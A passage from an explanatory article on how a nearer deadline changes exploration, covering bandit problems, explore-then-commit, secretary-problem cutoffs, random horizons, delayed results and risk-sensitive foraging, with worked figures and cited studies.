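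The loss in this example is small, and the two policies disagree only within a narrow range. Lattimore calculated the optimal policy for two arms and 2,000 rounds accurately enough to compare it with the finite-horizon index, and the two behaved almost identically. *The Gittins Index* (2025), a tutorial, similarly reports that the index gives strong policies in various other problems where the theorem does not apply, including some in which a computer has to schedule jobs so that very few wait a long time.

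Kaufmann (2016), in *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation*, observes that the exact optimum is often too hard to compute, so approximations matter in practice. Kaufmann also uses the finite-horizon index to justify two variants of UCB, and proves that both are optimal in the limit of a very long horizon. The finite-horizon index is therefore a good guide to what a near-optimal player does with several uncertain arms, including the decline of the bonus towards the end, but this does not prove that the optimal player explores less at every step.

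### Testing first and committing later

Many people who run experiments use a simpler plan called explore-then-commit. They try each option a fixed number of times, pick the one with the higher average, and use it from then on. This plan makes it easy to see how the horizon affects the amount of testing.

Take two arms with normally distributed payoffs and a standard deviation of 1. One arm is better by Δ on average, and the player knows the size of this gap but not which arm is better. Testing each arm m times costs mΔ, because half of the tests go to the worse arm. If the player then commits to the worse arm, the cost is another Δ in each remaining round. The chance of this mistake is at most e^(−mΔ²/4), so with n rounds in total the expected loss is at most

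mΔ + nΔ × e^(−mΔ²/4).

More testing raises the first term and lowers the second. The sum is smallest when

m = (4/Δ²) × log(nΔ²/4),

rounded up to a whole number. If the gap is 0.5, this gives 67 tests per arm for 1,000 rounds and 30 for 100 rounds.

The formula gives a larger m than is optimal because it minimises an upper bound on the loss, and that bound overstates the chance of a mistake. For normal payoffs, one can calculate that chance exactly and choose the m with the smallest true expected loss. The best values of m are then 38 and 12.

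| | 1,000 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Tests per arm, from the formula | 67 | 30 |
| Share of all rounds spent testing | 13% | 60% |
| Tests per arm, exact optimum | 38 | 12 |
| Share of all rounds spent testing | 8% | 24% |
| Chance of committing to the worse arm, exact optimum | 1.5% | 11% |

By either calculation, the player with less time runs fewer tests, but they take up a larger share of the available time. That player also accepts a much higher risk of choosing the wrong arm. A mistake lasts for 924 rounds in the longer problem but only 76 in the shorter one, so preventing it justifies fewer tests.

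In the formula, each tenfold increase in the number of rounds adds about 37 tests per arm. The optimal size of the clinical trials described earlier grows much faster, with the square root of the number of patients, because the doctors in that example do not know the gap between the treatments. With more patients to benefit, they have reason to look for smaller differences, which take far more tests to detect. Here the gap is always 0.5, so a longer horizon only makes it worth being more certain which arm is better.

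*On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) shows that any explore-then-commit strategy is suboptimal even for two Gaussian arms, including one that uses the results to decide when to stop exploring. In the restaurant problem, a single switch from exploring to exploiting was optimal because one visit revealed how good a restaurant was. With noisy payoffs, the player may discover after committing that the chosen arm is worse than it looked, but an explore-then-commit strategy does not let the player switch back.

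### Settling on the worse arm for good

Even an optimal player, who can return to either arm at any time, may settle on the worse one and never find out. Economists call this incomplete learning. Michael Rothschild described it in 1974 using a shopkeeper who does not know which of two prices earns more. Even if the shopkeeper experiments optimally, there is some chance of charging the less profitable price forever.

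Suppose a player with a discount factor of 0.99 can choose between a sure payoff of 0.75 and an untested success-or-failure arm with a uniform prior. The arm's Gittins index is 0.870, so the player tries it. If the first pull fails, the index drops to 0.701 and the player switches to the sure payoff. The player then learns nothing more about the arm, and the horizon stays the same because the chance of ending is constant, so the player never has a reason to switch back.

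A quarter of all arms under this prior have a success rate above 0.75. On average, one in eight of these better arms fails on its first pull, and the player abandons it permanently. The player abandons others later, after a success or two. This is still the right policy, because only one in 16 of the arms that fail on the first pull is better than the sure payoff, and the player would lose more by continuing to test the failed arms than he would gain by finding those few.

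With a shorter horizon, the player misses more of the better arms. At a discount factor of 0.9, the untested arm's index is only 0.703, which is below the sure payoff, so the player takes the sure payoff from the start and misses every better arm.

When both arms are uncertain, the player keeps learning, but only about the arm in use. If that arm performs about as well as expected, the player stays with it and never corrects a mistakenly low estimate of the other. Given unlimited time, a player who follows UCB eventually tries the other arm again, because its bonus grows while it goes unused.

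Villar and colleagues measured the consequences in simulated clinical trials of 148 patients each, in which the standard treatment worked 30% of the time and the new one 50%. They ran 10,000 trials with each rule for allocating patients and recorded how often a final statistical test detected that the new treatment was better.

| Rule | Patients given the better treatment | Average successes | Trials that detected the difference |
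|---|---|---|---|
| Equal random allocation | 50% | 59.2 | 81% |
| UCB | 72% | 66.0 | 80% |
| Highest estimated success rate | 78% | 67.8 | 23% |
| Gittins index | 86% | 70.2 | 36% |
| Finite-horizon index | 88% | 70.7 | 28% |

Giving every patient the new treatment would have produced 74 successes on average, so the finite-horizon index comes close to the best possible result. But it gave the standard treatment to only 16 or 17 patients in a typical trial, too few for a reliable comparison. Choosing the treatment with the highest estimated success rate, with no bonus, did better for the patients than UCB, but its results varied much more from trial to trial, as one would expect from a rule that can stop using the better treatment after a few early failures.

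As a remedy, Villar and colleagues propose assigning a fixed share of patients to the standard treatment at random and using the index to choose among the new ones. The value of a reliable comparison depends partly on who will use it. The finite-horizon index in these simulations counts only the 148 patients in the trial. If the results will also determine the treatment of 10,000 later patients, the horizon should include them, and the doctors should be willing to test for longer.

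## What do secretary-style stopping rules say about a shorter search?

An employer in the secretary problem cannot call back a rejected applicant, whereas a diner can return to an old favourite and a doctor can go back to the standard treatment. The employer should still skip fewer applicants when the list is shorter, but in the classic version the number skipped falls roughly in proportion to the length of the list, so the share skipped stays near 37%. That share depends heavily on what the employer wants and knows.

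### The cutoff rule

Only an applicant who is the best so far can be the best of all, so the employer should reject everyone else. If the i-th of n applicants is the best so far, the chance that nobody later is better is i/n. This chance rises as the interviews go on, while the chance of succeeding by waiting falls. The best policy is therefore to reject the first r applicants and then hire the next one who is better than everyone before. An employer who reaches the last applicant has to hire that one.

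With three applicants, the best value of r is 1. The applicants can arrive in six equally likely orders. The rule fails in the two orders that start with the best applicant, and in the one that runs from worst to best, where the employer hires the middle applicant before seeing the best. It succeeds in the other three.

For longer lists, suppose the best applicant is in position i, somewhere after the first r. The employer hires them only if nobody in between has already triggered the rule, which means that the best of the first i − 1 applicants must be among the first r. The chance of that is r/(i − 1). The best applicant is equally likely to be in any position, so the overall chance of success is

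P(n, r) = (r/n) × [1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/(n − 1)].

Comparing this formula for r and r + 1 gives an exact test, which Sánchez Galán (2026), in *Secretary Problem Thresholds and Convergents of 1/e*, sets out. Skipping one more applicant helps as long as

1/(r + 1) + 1/(r + 2) + … + 1/(n − 1) > 1.

With five applicants and r = 1, the sum is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or 1.08, so the employer should skip another. With r = 2, the sum is 0.58, so skipping two is enough. This is one-step look-ahead again, comparing the current best-so-far applicant with the next best-so-far applicant. Ferguson credits Eugene Dynkin with showing in 1963 that the problem is monotone, which is why looking one step ahead is enough.

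When the list is long, the sum in the formula for P(n, r) is close to the natural logarithm of n/r. Writing x for the share skipped, r/n, the chance of success is about

x × log(1/x).

Its slope is log(1/x) − 1, which is zero when x = 1/e, or about 0.368. The chance of success at that point is also 1/e.

| Applicants | Skipped | Share skipped | Chance of success | Average number interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
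| 3 | 1 | 33% | 0.500 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 40% | 0.433 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 3 | 30% | 0.399 | 7.0 |
| 30 | 11 | 37% | 0.379 | 22.4 |
| 100 | 37 | 37% | 0.371 | 74.1 |

The share of applicants to skip changes unevenly for short lists because the employer can only skip whole applicants. Kepler had eleven candidates, so the rule would have had him skip the first four. Ferguson remarks that the fifth, whom Kepler eventually married, was the first one the rule would have allowed him to choose.

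A 37% chance of picking the best of 100 applicants is high enough to surprise people. *Knowing When to Stop* (Hill, 2009) describes how the mathematician John Elton made money from this in the US Air Force. Elton asked other airmen to write 100 different numbers on slips of paper, then bet that he could turn the slips over one at a time and stop at the highest. He collected ten dollars when he won and paid one when he lost, an average profit of about three dollars a game at these odds.

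The employer can fail in two ways. With 100 applicants, there is a 37% chance that the best one is among those skipped, in which case nobody later can beat them and the employer ends up with the last applicant. There is another 26% chance that the employer hires somebody who is the best so far before the best applicant arrives. Skipping more applicants makes the first failure more likely and the second less likely. Near the optimum these effects almost cancel, so the exact number skipped matters little. The employer still succeeds about 35% of the time after skipping 25 or 50 applicants.

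### When the deadline moves

Suppose an employer expects 100 applicants, has interviewed and rejected 20, and then learns that only ten more will come. The total is now 30, so the cutoff drops from 37 to 11. The employer has already passed the new cutoff and should hire the next applicant who is better than all the earlier ones.

The chance of success from this point is

(20/30) × (1/20 + 1/21 + … + 1/29),

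or about 28%. Before the news it was 37%, and an employer who had known from the start that there would be 30 applicants would have had a 38% chance. Most of the loss is beyond repair, because there is a two-thirds chance that the best of the 30 is among the 20 already rejected. If the best is still to come, the rule finds them 83% of the time.

An employer who ignores the news and keeps waiting for the 38th applicant gets the 30th by default, and succeeds one time in 30. Restarting the rule on the ten who remain would also be a mistake, because the employer has already learned from the first 20 interviews what a good applicant looks like. The rule in the table for ten applicants is to skip three, but an employer who skips three more before looking for a new best succeeds only 21% of the time.

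The effect is easiest to see if the news comes during the 20th interview and that applicant is the best so far. Out of 100 applicants, this one has a 20% chance of being the best overall, while continuing the search gives a 37% chance of hiring the best, so the employer should keep looking. Out of 30, the same evidence gives this applicant a 67% chance, while continuing gives 28%, so the employer should hire them.

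A smaller cut might have had a smaller effect. After 20 rejections, the employer should be ready to hire the next best-so-far applicant if the new total is 56 or less, but should skip at least one more if it is 57 or more. The decision depends on how far through the list the employer is, not just on how many applicants are left. With ten to come after 20 interviews, the employer should be ready to hire, but with ten to come after only two, the employer should skip two more, since the cutoff for a list of 12 is four.

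### When second best is worth something

The classic problem gives no reward for hiring anyone but the best candidate. Moser dropped this all-or-nothing payoff in 1956, in a simplified version of Cayley's lottery. The searcher sees the actual value of each option, knows in advance that values are uniform between 0 and 1, and wants to maximize the average value of the option they choose. They still can't return to an earlier option, and they must take the last one if they reach it.

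The solution works backwards from the end. Hill illustrates the method with a die that a player may roll up to five times, receiving the number shown on the roll where they stop. One roll is worth 3.5 on average, so with one roll left the player should stop at a 4 or higher. Two rolls played this way are worth 4.25 on average, so with two left the player should stop only at a 5 or a 6. The same rule holds with three or four left. If the game allowed a sixth roll, the player would have five left after the first and should stop there only at a 6.

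For uniform values, let v(k) be the average result that the searcher can expect from k further options. Faced with an option worth more than v(k), the searcher should take it, and otherwise go on. The value of having one more option is therefore the average of the larger of v(k) and a new draw, which is the same calculation as for the better of two restaurants:

v(k + 1) = (1 + v(k)²)/2, starting from v(1) = 1/2.

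| Options still to come | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 29 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest value worth taking | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.695 | 0.742 | 0.850 | 0.942 | 0.981 |

A searcher who already knows the distribution has no need to reject early options to learn from them. A first option worth 0.99 is good enough to accept even with 99 still to come. A shorter horizon lowers the standard instead of moving a cutoff. In the example of the moved deadline, the standard for the 21st option falls from about 0.98 to 0.85. Gnedin (2026), in *Optimal Stopping for the Uniform Distribution*, reports that when the number of options n is large, the searcher stops about a third of the way through on average and falls short of the maximum of 1 by about 2/n. A prophet who could see every value in advance would fall short by about half as much.

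Knowing the values also helps a searcher who wants only the very best. Ferguson puts the chance of success at at least 58% when the values are known, compared with 37% from ranks alone.

*A new secretary problem with rank-based selection and cardinal payoffs* (Bearden, 2006) combines features of both problems. The employer learns only whether each applicant is the best so far, as in the classic rule, but receives the hired applicant's true value, which is again uniform between 0 and 1. The employer should be willing to hire from about applicant number √n onward, which means skipping only nine applicants out of 100.

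| Rule for 100 applicants | Chance of hiring the best | Chance of having to consider the last applicant | Average value of the hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip 37 | 37% | 37% | 0.802 |
| Skip 9 | 22% | 9% | 0.905 |

Bearden found the square root unintuitive and admitted he had no simple explanation for it. Most of the explanation is in the two middle columns. The best of ten applicants is already worth 10/11 on average, so looking longer can add very little to the quality of a successful search. But it greatly increases the risk of reaching the end and having to take the last applicant, who is worth 1/2 on average. The classic employer does not mind that risk, because a mediocre hire and a nearly perfect one both count as failure.

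With 30 applicants instead of 100, Bearden's employer should skip the first four or five; either number does equally well. The number skipped falls by about half, but the share skipped rises from 9% to about 15%, as it did for shorter restaurant stays. Moving the deadline after 20 interviews doesn't change this employer's decisions, because by then they would hire any new best-so-far applicant under either total.

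*An Asymptotic Analysis on Generalized Secretary Problem* (2019) argues that a cutoff of order √n is right for most payoff functions and presents this as a challenge to the 37% rule. Other goals require a later cutoff. *The Best-or-Worst and the Postdoc problems with random number of candidates* (Bayón, Fortuny and colleagues, 2018) reports that an employer who succeeds only by hiring the second-best applicant should skip the first half of the list, and will succeed about a quarter of the time.

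Hill also describes an employer who is happy with either of the two best applicants. After an initial period of only looking, this employer accepts any applicant who is the best so far, and later also accepts one who is second-best so far, succeeding more than 57% of the time. The standard therefore relaxes towards the end of the search, unlike in the classic problem, where an applicant who is not the best so far is worthless at every stage.

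### When nobody knows how many will come

All of these employers know how many applicants there are. An employer who doesn't know takes an extra risk when rejecting someone, because that applicant may be the last. Presman and Sonin (1972), in *The best choice problem for a random number of objects*, worked out the consequences of this uncertainty for several distributions of the number of applicants.

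Suppose that every number from 1 to N is equally likely. If the employer skips xN applicants and the true number turns out to be tN, the chance of success is about (x/t) × log(t/x) when t is larger than x, and zero otherwise. Averaging over all values of t gives

x × [log(1/x)]²/2.

The chance of success is largest when log(1/x) = 2, so the cutoff is N/e², or 13.5% of the maximum number of applicants, and the chance of success is 2/e², about 27%. With a maximum of 100, the employer should skip the first 13. The average number of applicants is then about 50, and an employer who knew that exactly 50 would come should skip 18. Uncertainty about the number of applicants shortens exploration here, even though the expected number is the same.

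The cutoff depends on how uncertain the number of candidates is. If the number follows a Poisson distribution with a large average, it is usually close to that average in proportional terms. With an average of 100, for example, it usually falls between 80 and 120. Bayón and colleagues cite Presman and Sonin's result that the cutoff in this case is again about 37% of the average, with a success rate of about 37%.

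For some distributions of the number of applicants, there is no single cutoff, because passing a likely deadline can lengthen the expected horizon and make exploration worthwhile again. Bayón and colleagues give the example of a list that has 100 applicants with probability 0.99 and 1,000 with probability 0.01. A best-so-far applicant in position 100 is almost certainly the best of all, so the employer should hire them. But if a 101st applicant appears, the list must have 1,000 applicants, and the employer should go back to skipping until 368 have passed.

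Zhang and Jaillet (2023), in *Secretary Problems with Random Number of Candidates*, prove that a well-chosen single cutoff achieves at least 1/e of the best possible chance of success for any distribution of the number of applicants. That best chance can be low. They describe a distribution, constructed in 1982, for which the employer can do no better than hire the first applicant. With a maximum of 100 applicants, this succeeds 19% of the time.

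The same uncertainty makes a searcher less demanding when they can see each option's value. In *Full information problem with random horizon*, Entwistle and Sofronov (2025) study a searcher who sees uniform values and gets nothing if the sequence ends before they choose. The chance that another option will appear discounts the value of waiting. If that chance is always 90%, there are ten options on average, and the searcher should accept anything worth at least 0.63 at every stage. With exactly ten options, the standard starts at 0.85 and doesn't fall below 0.63 until the eighth. In the restaurant problem, a constant chance of leaving only replaced the number of nights left with its average. Here, the risk of ending with nothing keeps the standard low from the start.

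### A clock instead of a count

The 37% figure applies again when an employer has no idea how many people will apply but knows when they tend to arrive. *A Unified Approach to a Class of Best Choice Problems* (Bruss, 1984) treats each applicant's arrival time as an independent draw from a known distribution. The employer should look without hiring until the moment by which any given applicant has a 1/e (about 37%) chance of having arrived, and then hire the next one who is the best so far. If applications are equally likely on every day of a calendar year, that moment is in mid-May.

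To see why this works, suppose arrivals are spread evenly between times 0 and 1, the employer starts hiring at time x, and the best applicant arrives at a later time t. If anyone came earlier, the best of those earlier applicants is equally likely to have come at any moment before t. There is therefore an x/t chance that they came during the looking period, in which case the employer hires nobody before the best applicant arrives. If nobody came earlier, the employer is certain to hire the best applicant. Integrating x/t over t from x to 1 again gives x × log(1/x), and the cases with no earlier arrivals can only raise the chance of success. With x = 1/e, that chance is therefore at least 1/e for any number of applicants.

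The clock is useful because it shows how much of the process is over. When the total is unknown, twenty applicants could be nearly all of them or hardly any, but about 37% of the year's applicants should have arrived by the middle of May, however many there are. *The Secretary Problem with an Unknown Number of Options* (1981) had already presented a procedure that approaches the same success rate when arrival times are exponentially distributed.

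Bruss's rule guarantees at least a 1/e chance of choosing the best applicant, but it is not optimal. Zhang and Jaillet note that Bruss and Rogers showed this in 2022, and that Gnedin found many other strategies that reach 1/e as the number of applicants grows. The rule also requires knowing the distribution of arrival times, which is a strong requirement for a process that happens only once, as when people apply the 1/e rule to AI timelines.

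### Why 37% is not a general rule for learning and acting

In the classic problem, the employer keeps interviewing after the 37% cutoff but can now hire, and sees 74 of the 100 applicants on average. The rule is therefore not advice to spend 37% of the available time learning and the other 63% acting on what one has learned. The employer also gains nothing by finishing early, because a hire on the last day counts for as much as a hire on the 38th.

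Suppose instead that the best applicant produces one unit of value for every interview slot left after the hire, and that any other applicant still produces nothing. The employer now has a reason to stop sooner. For a long list, the expected value from skipping a share x is proportional to

x × [log(1/x) − 1 + x],

which is largest when log(1/x) = 2 − 2x. The cutoff falls from 37% to about 20%. This employer still insists on the very best, so the change comes entirely from counting the time spent acting.

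A shorter horizon raises the share of time spent exploring for the restaurant visitor with uniform values and for the player who tests two arms before committing, both of whom collect rewards throughout. It barely changes the share for the employer in the classic secretary problem. The restaurant visitor's 39% for a one-week stay is close to 1/e only by coincidence.

The ban on recall matters just as much. If rejected applicants would still accept the job, an employer who cares only about the final hire should interview all 100 and hire the best, which would always succeed. Cutting the list to 30 would reduce exploration from 100 interviews to 30, but exploration would still take up the whole search.

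## When does a nearer deadline not reduce exploration?

An employer who can call back any applicant and cares only about the final hire has no reason to stop interviewing early just because the list of applicants is shorter. Several other changes to the standard problems also weaken a deadline's effect on exploration, and some reverse it.

### When only the final choice counts

Best-arm identification is the noisy version of that employer's problem. A player tests several arms and then recommends one, and only that arm's quality matters. As *On Sequential Elimination Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2016) explains, the player either has a fixed number of pulls and wants the best chance of choosing correctly, or must reach a fixed level of confidence in as few pulls as possible.

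Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely-Armed and Continuous-Armed Bandits*, compare two kinds of trial. When doctors test treatments for a severe disease, the patients in the trial are ill, and a bad treatment harms them. When a company tests formulas for a skin cream, it sells nothing until the tests are over, so only the formula it finally chooses matters. *Bayesian Best-Arm Identification for Selecting Influenza Mitigation Strategies* (2017) applies the second approach to epidemic planning. Each pull runs a simulated epidemic, so trying a poor strategy makes nobody ill.

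Take the two arms from the explore-then-commit example, with a standard deviation of 1 and a gap of 0.5 between their averages.

| | Every round counts | Only the recommendation counts |
|---|---|---|
| Tests per arm, 100 rounds | 12 | 50 |
| Chance of choosing the worse arm | 11% | 0.6% |
| Tests per arm, 1,000 rounds | 38 | 500 |
| Chance of choosing the worse arm | 1.5% | practically zero |

When only the final recommendation counts, the player explores in every round, however long the horizon. A shorter horizon reduces the total number of exploratory pulls only because there are fewer rounds. Unlike in an ordinary bandit, even information from the last pull is useful, because it can change the recommendation.

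If the player instead needs 99% confidence, 44 tests of each arm, or 88 rounds in total, are enough. Moving the deadline from 1,000 rounds to 100 therefore does not reduce exploration.

The two goals also call for different ways of testing. Bubeck and colleagues prove that, with three or more success-or-failure arms, the smaller the losses a strategy guarantees during testing, the higher its minimum expected loss afterwards. UCB, for example, pulls inferior-looking arms only about log n times in n rounds. Suppose the best arm succeeds half the time, but the player pulls it only ten times in 1,000 rounds. It has a one in 1,024 chance of failing every time and being overlooked. If the player divides the rounds equally among three arms, the best one gets about 333 pulls and is practically certain to succeed at least once.

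Equal testing is only certain to have this advantage when there are many rounds. Bubeck and colleagues also find that UCB can give better recommendations over short or moderate horizons, since equal testing wastes pulls on arms that are clearly bad. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes a compromise called Successive Rejects, which tests all the remaining arms equally and drops the worst one after each phase.

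Many real trials fall between the two extremes. In *Two-Stage Bandits*, Clayton and Witmer (1988) study a problem in which first-stage results are discounted and the player must then use a single arm at full value. With the same two arms and 100 later users, the best plan is to test each arm 12 times if results during testing count in full, but 39 times if they count for a tenth as much.

### When the options keep changing

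Suppose every restaurant in the city hires a new chef after every seventh night, which makes all the old ratings worthless. A 28-night stay then becomes four separate seven-night problems. The visitor explores on about 11 nights on average, compared with 5.3 if the chefs stay the same. On the eighth night the visitor has to start exploring again, even though the end of the stay is a week closer.

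Cutting this stay from 28 nights to 14 does not change any decision in the first two weeks. Cutting it to ten lowers the thresholds in the second week, because the stay now ends before the chefs change again. Optimal exploration depends on how long a discovery will remain useful, and a deadline shortens that time only if it comes before the next change.

The visitor in this example knows when the chefs will change, but the player in Besbes, Gur and Zeevi's (2019) *Optimal Exploration–Exploitation in a Multi-armed Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* knows only a limit, V, on how far the arms' average payoffs can move in total over T rounds. Their proof uses a similar construction. One illustration divides a game of 64 rounds into four blocks of 16. In each block, a randomly chosen arm succeeds 75% of the time and the other succeeds 50% of the time, so nothing the player learns in one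 block helps in the next.

At regular intervals, the policy discards everything it has learned and starts again, because older results, though they reduce the noise in an estimate, may describe an arm that has since changed. The policy explores in roughly V^(1/3) × T^(2/3) rounds, compared with about √T when the arms don't change. The next table ignores constant factors.

| Rounds | No change | Total change fixed at V = 1 | Steady change, V = T/1,000 |
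|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 (3.2%) | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 (0.1%) | 10,000 (1%) | 100,000 (10%) |

When the arms change at a steady rate, the share of rounds spent exploring does not depend on the horizon. Besbes and colleagues designed their policy to protect against the worst possible pattern of changes, and they note that it explores too much if the arms are more stable. A player who knows which round is last should still stop exploring just before it.

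### When passing a date means more time

Suppose a visitor's job in the city is equally likely to last three nights or 30, and they will learn which only after the third night. They know from an earlier trip of a restaurant worth 0.82.

At the start, the expected stay is 16.5 nights. If the job continues past the third night, 27 nights remain. The hazard rate (the chance that the stay ends after the current night) is zero for the first two nights, 50% on the third, and zero again until the thirtieth. The next table compares the threshold from one-step look-ahead with the exact threshold, found by working backwards from the last night.

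| Night | Expected nights left | One-step threshold | Exact threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5 | 0.802 | 0.760 |
| 2 | 15.5 | 0.797 | 0.737 |
| 3 | 14.5 | 0.792 | 0.702 |
| 4 | 27 | 0.839 | 0.839 |

The visitor should therefore return to the familiar restaurant for three nights and start exploring on the fourth, if there is one. This plan earns 13.67 on average. Exploring on the first night and continuing optimally earns 13.57, and never exploring earns 13.53.

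One-step look-ahead is unreliable here because it compares exploring now with never exploring. The visitor can also wait, and will learn without any effort whether there is time to benefit from a search. By waiting, the visitor gives up at most a few nights at a better restaurant and avoids a search that would be mostly wasted if the job ended early. Even someone whose best restaurant is worth 0.79 should wait, although under the one-step rule they would explore on the first night.

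The thresholds still fall as the possible early deadline approaches, then jump once it has passed. An employer who doesn't know whether a list has 100 or 1,000 applicants has a similar reason to resume looking if the list continues past 100.

*Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits* (Berry and Fristedt, 1979) gives a condition that rules out this kind of delayed exploration when a player chooses between a known arm and an uncertain success-or-failure arm. If the weights on future rounds form a regular sequence, a player who chooses the known arm once should stay with it. When each weight is the chance that the round takes place, regularity means that the expected number of rounds left never rises. A fixed deadline and a constant hazard rate both satisfy this condition, but the visitor's job does not, because the expected number of nights left jumps from 14.5 to 27.

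### When results arrive late

A doctor may have to wait weeks to see whether a treatment has worked. Suppose the restaurant visitor likewise learns the value of each meal d nights later than usual. With n nights left, a discovery made tonight is then useful on only n − 1 − d later nights, and the expected gain from one more new restaurant becomes

(1 − b)²/2 × (n − 1 − d) − (b − 1/2).

This is the original formula with n − d in place of n. A visitor who is not waiting for any results should therefore explore when b is below √(n − d)/(√(n − d) + 1). Someone whose best restaurant is worth 0.75 needs 9 nights to justify exploring if results are immediate, but 14 nights if results arrive 5 nights late.

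A nearer deadline lowers the threshold more when results are delayed, because the delay takes up a larger share of the time left. Cutting the remaining stay from 28 nights to 14 lowers the threshold from 0.84 to 0.79 when results are immediate, and from 0.82 to 0.73 when they arrive a week late.

Delay can still increase the total amount of exploration. If a visitor arrives knowing nothing and gets each rating a week late, they have no rating to use until the ninth night. Until then, returning to a restaurant is worth no more on average than trying another, so they should try a new one on each of the first eight nights. Those eight restaurants already exceed the average of 5.3 tried over a whole 28-night stay with immediate ratings. The visitor explores more at the start but has to stop exploring longer before the end of the stay.

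### When a target must be met

Suppose a player needs ten points to win a prize and cares only about winning it. A safe option gives four points each round, and a risky option gives ten with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. With three rounds left, the player is certain to win by taking the safe option every time. With two rounds left, the safe option gives only eight points in total, so the player should choose the risky option both times, which wins the prize 36% of the time.

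With the nearer deadline, the player now prefers an option with half the average payoff. The player already knows the odds and learns nothing useful from the results, so this is a gamble, though an observer could mistake it for exploration. One test is whether the choice would still make sense if the results stayed hidden until the end. Hiding them would remove the reason to explore but leave the gamble just as attractive.

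Biologists study similar choices in risk-sensitive foraging theory. A small bird may need to store enough energy by dusk to survive the night. If a steady food source will not provide enough, a variable source with the same average gives the bird some chance of surviving. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* traces the idea to experiments by Caraco and colleagues, in which yellow-eyed juncos preferred a variable supply of seeds when short of energy and a constant supply otherwise. This pattern became known as the energy budget rule. The article also describes a later correction by Lim and colleagues, who argue that animals should become indifferent to risk when their energy budget is very low or very high. An animal that will almost certainly starve or almost certainly survive has little to gain or lose from variability.

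Banerjee and Thaker (2025), in *Risk-sensitive foraging in a tropical lizard*, tested 46 wild-caught lizards. One dish always held two mealworms, while another held either none or four with equal probability. They first trained the lizards to associate each dish's colour with its contents. They then gave each lizard 28 trials, and one group fasted for two days between trials.

| Group | Constant dish, average choices | Variable dish, average choices |
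|---|---|---|
| Fed daily | 9.9 | 7.3 |
| Starved for 48 hours between test days | 7.5 | 10.0 |

The hungry lizards ate about as many mealworms as the others, as expected, since both dishes had the same average. The experiment fits the energy budget rule, but *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings* describes an extensive literature that gives the rule only weak support. Banerjee and Thaker also mention several studies in which starving animals avoided risk or ignored it. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats left risky patches sooner than standard ones when the next patch was close, but showed no preference when it was far away.

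*Foraging in a non-foraging task* (Mochizuki, Harasawa and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Kolling and colleagues in which people made eight risky choices in a row and kept their winnings only if the total reached a target. Participants took more risks as the shortfall per remaining choice rose. A player who is 40 points short needs five points per choice with eight choices left, but ten with four left, so a nearer deadline can encourage gambling even when the shortfall stays the same. In the paper's own simulations, ignoring risk was always best for maximizing the average score, but the best attitude to risk for reaching a minimum score depended on how much the player needed and how generous the options were.

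The distinction is less clear when the risky option is also unfamiliar. In an example from *Two-armed bandits with a goal* (Berry and Fristedt, 1979), a gambler wins or loses one unit per bet and wants to reach a goal before going broke. One arm is known to win half the time. The other either always wins or always loses, so a single pull reveals everything about it. The gambler should still use the familiar arm until they are down to their last unit.

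Suppose the gambler has five units, needs ten, and gives the unfamiliar arm a 50% chance of being the winning one. Testing that arm immediately succeeds 70% of the time. Keeping it in reserve until close to ruin succeeds 72% of the time, because the gambler has no deadline and may reach the goal without it. Berry and Fristedt compare this to diseases for which doctors use a risky treatment of unknown effectiveness only at a very advanced stage. They add that for some other diseases doctors use such treatments only while the patient is relatively healthy, and that some versions of their problem have this solution too.

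### When exploration is free or runs in parallel

If the visitor can try a new restaurant at lunch without giving up dinner anywhere, exploring doesn't reduce that night's reward. The information is worth less as fewer dinners remain, but its value never falls below zero, so the visitor should keep sampling. Even on the last day, lunch might lead to a better choice of dinner that evening.

Even a small fee makes the horizon matter again. If each sample costs 0.01, sampling is worthwhile while n(1 − b)²/2 exceeds 0.01, where n is the number of dinners left. The threshold is then 0.97 with 28 dinners left, 0.95 with seven and 0.86 with one, a much smaller fall than the original threshold's drop from 0.84 to 0.50 over the same period. The optimal threshold stays constant when people pay a fixed fee for each look, have no deadline and receive only the value they finally choose, as in an experiment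 that Christian and colleagues describe.

Bubeck and colleagues give the example of a program that plays the board game Go. Before each move, the program has limited time to simulate possible continuations, and simulating a terrible move takes no more time than simulating a good one. Exploitation can also provide information about the alternatives. If a shopkeeper knows that demand at every price depends on a single unknown number, they can learn about demand at all the other prices from sales at the current one, without experimenting.

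In a group, one person can explore while the rest exploit. Suppose ten people eat separately and share what they learn. If one of them tries a new restaurant, only that person risks a worse meal tonight, but all ten can benefit tomorrow. With two nights left, the threshold for sending one explorer is 0.77, compared with 0.59 for someone travelling alone. On the last night it is 0.50 in both cases, because there is no later meal at which anyone could use the discovery.

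A nearer deadline can increase exploration when tests can run in parallel. Suppose a firm needs one working component, worth 10, before a deadline. Each test costs 1, takes a month and has a 50% chance of finding a component that works. The firm can run several tests at once.

| Months left | Tests to start this month | Expected total number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.75 |
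| 1 | 3 | 3 |

With three months left, the firm should start with a single test, because it can save the cost of the others if the first succeeds. With one month left, it has no time to wait for a result before starting another test, so it should run three at once. The nearer deadline increases both the number of tests this month and the expected total. This assumes that the component is worth the same whenever the firm finds it. If the component earned money every month, finding it close to the deadline would be worth less, and a nearer deadline would again reduce exploration.

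### What "less time, less exploration" requires

The result follows most directly when all of these conditions hold:

- The chooser already knows an option that looks better for the next round than an untried one, so exploring costs reward now.
- The benefit of a discovery grows with the number of later choices that can use it.
- A discovery stays useful for as long as there are choices left to make.
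- The expected number of remaining choices falls as time passes.
- The chooser wants the highest average total, with no special reward for reaching a target.
- Tests run one after another, and each result arrives before the next decision.

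## Do people explore less as the end approaches?

In most experiments, people explore less when they have fewer choices left, as is optimal in theory. Psychologists have found this in tasks involving slot machines, apple trees, restaurants and airline tickets. But people do not seem to follow the optimal rule. Where experimenters could trace a threshold, it fell in roughly a straight line and depended on the share of the task that remained, not just the number of choices left.

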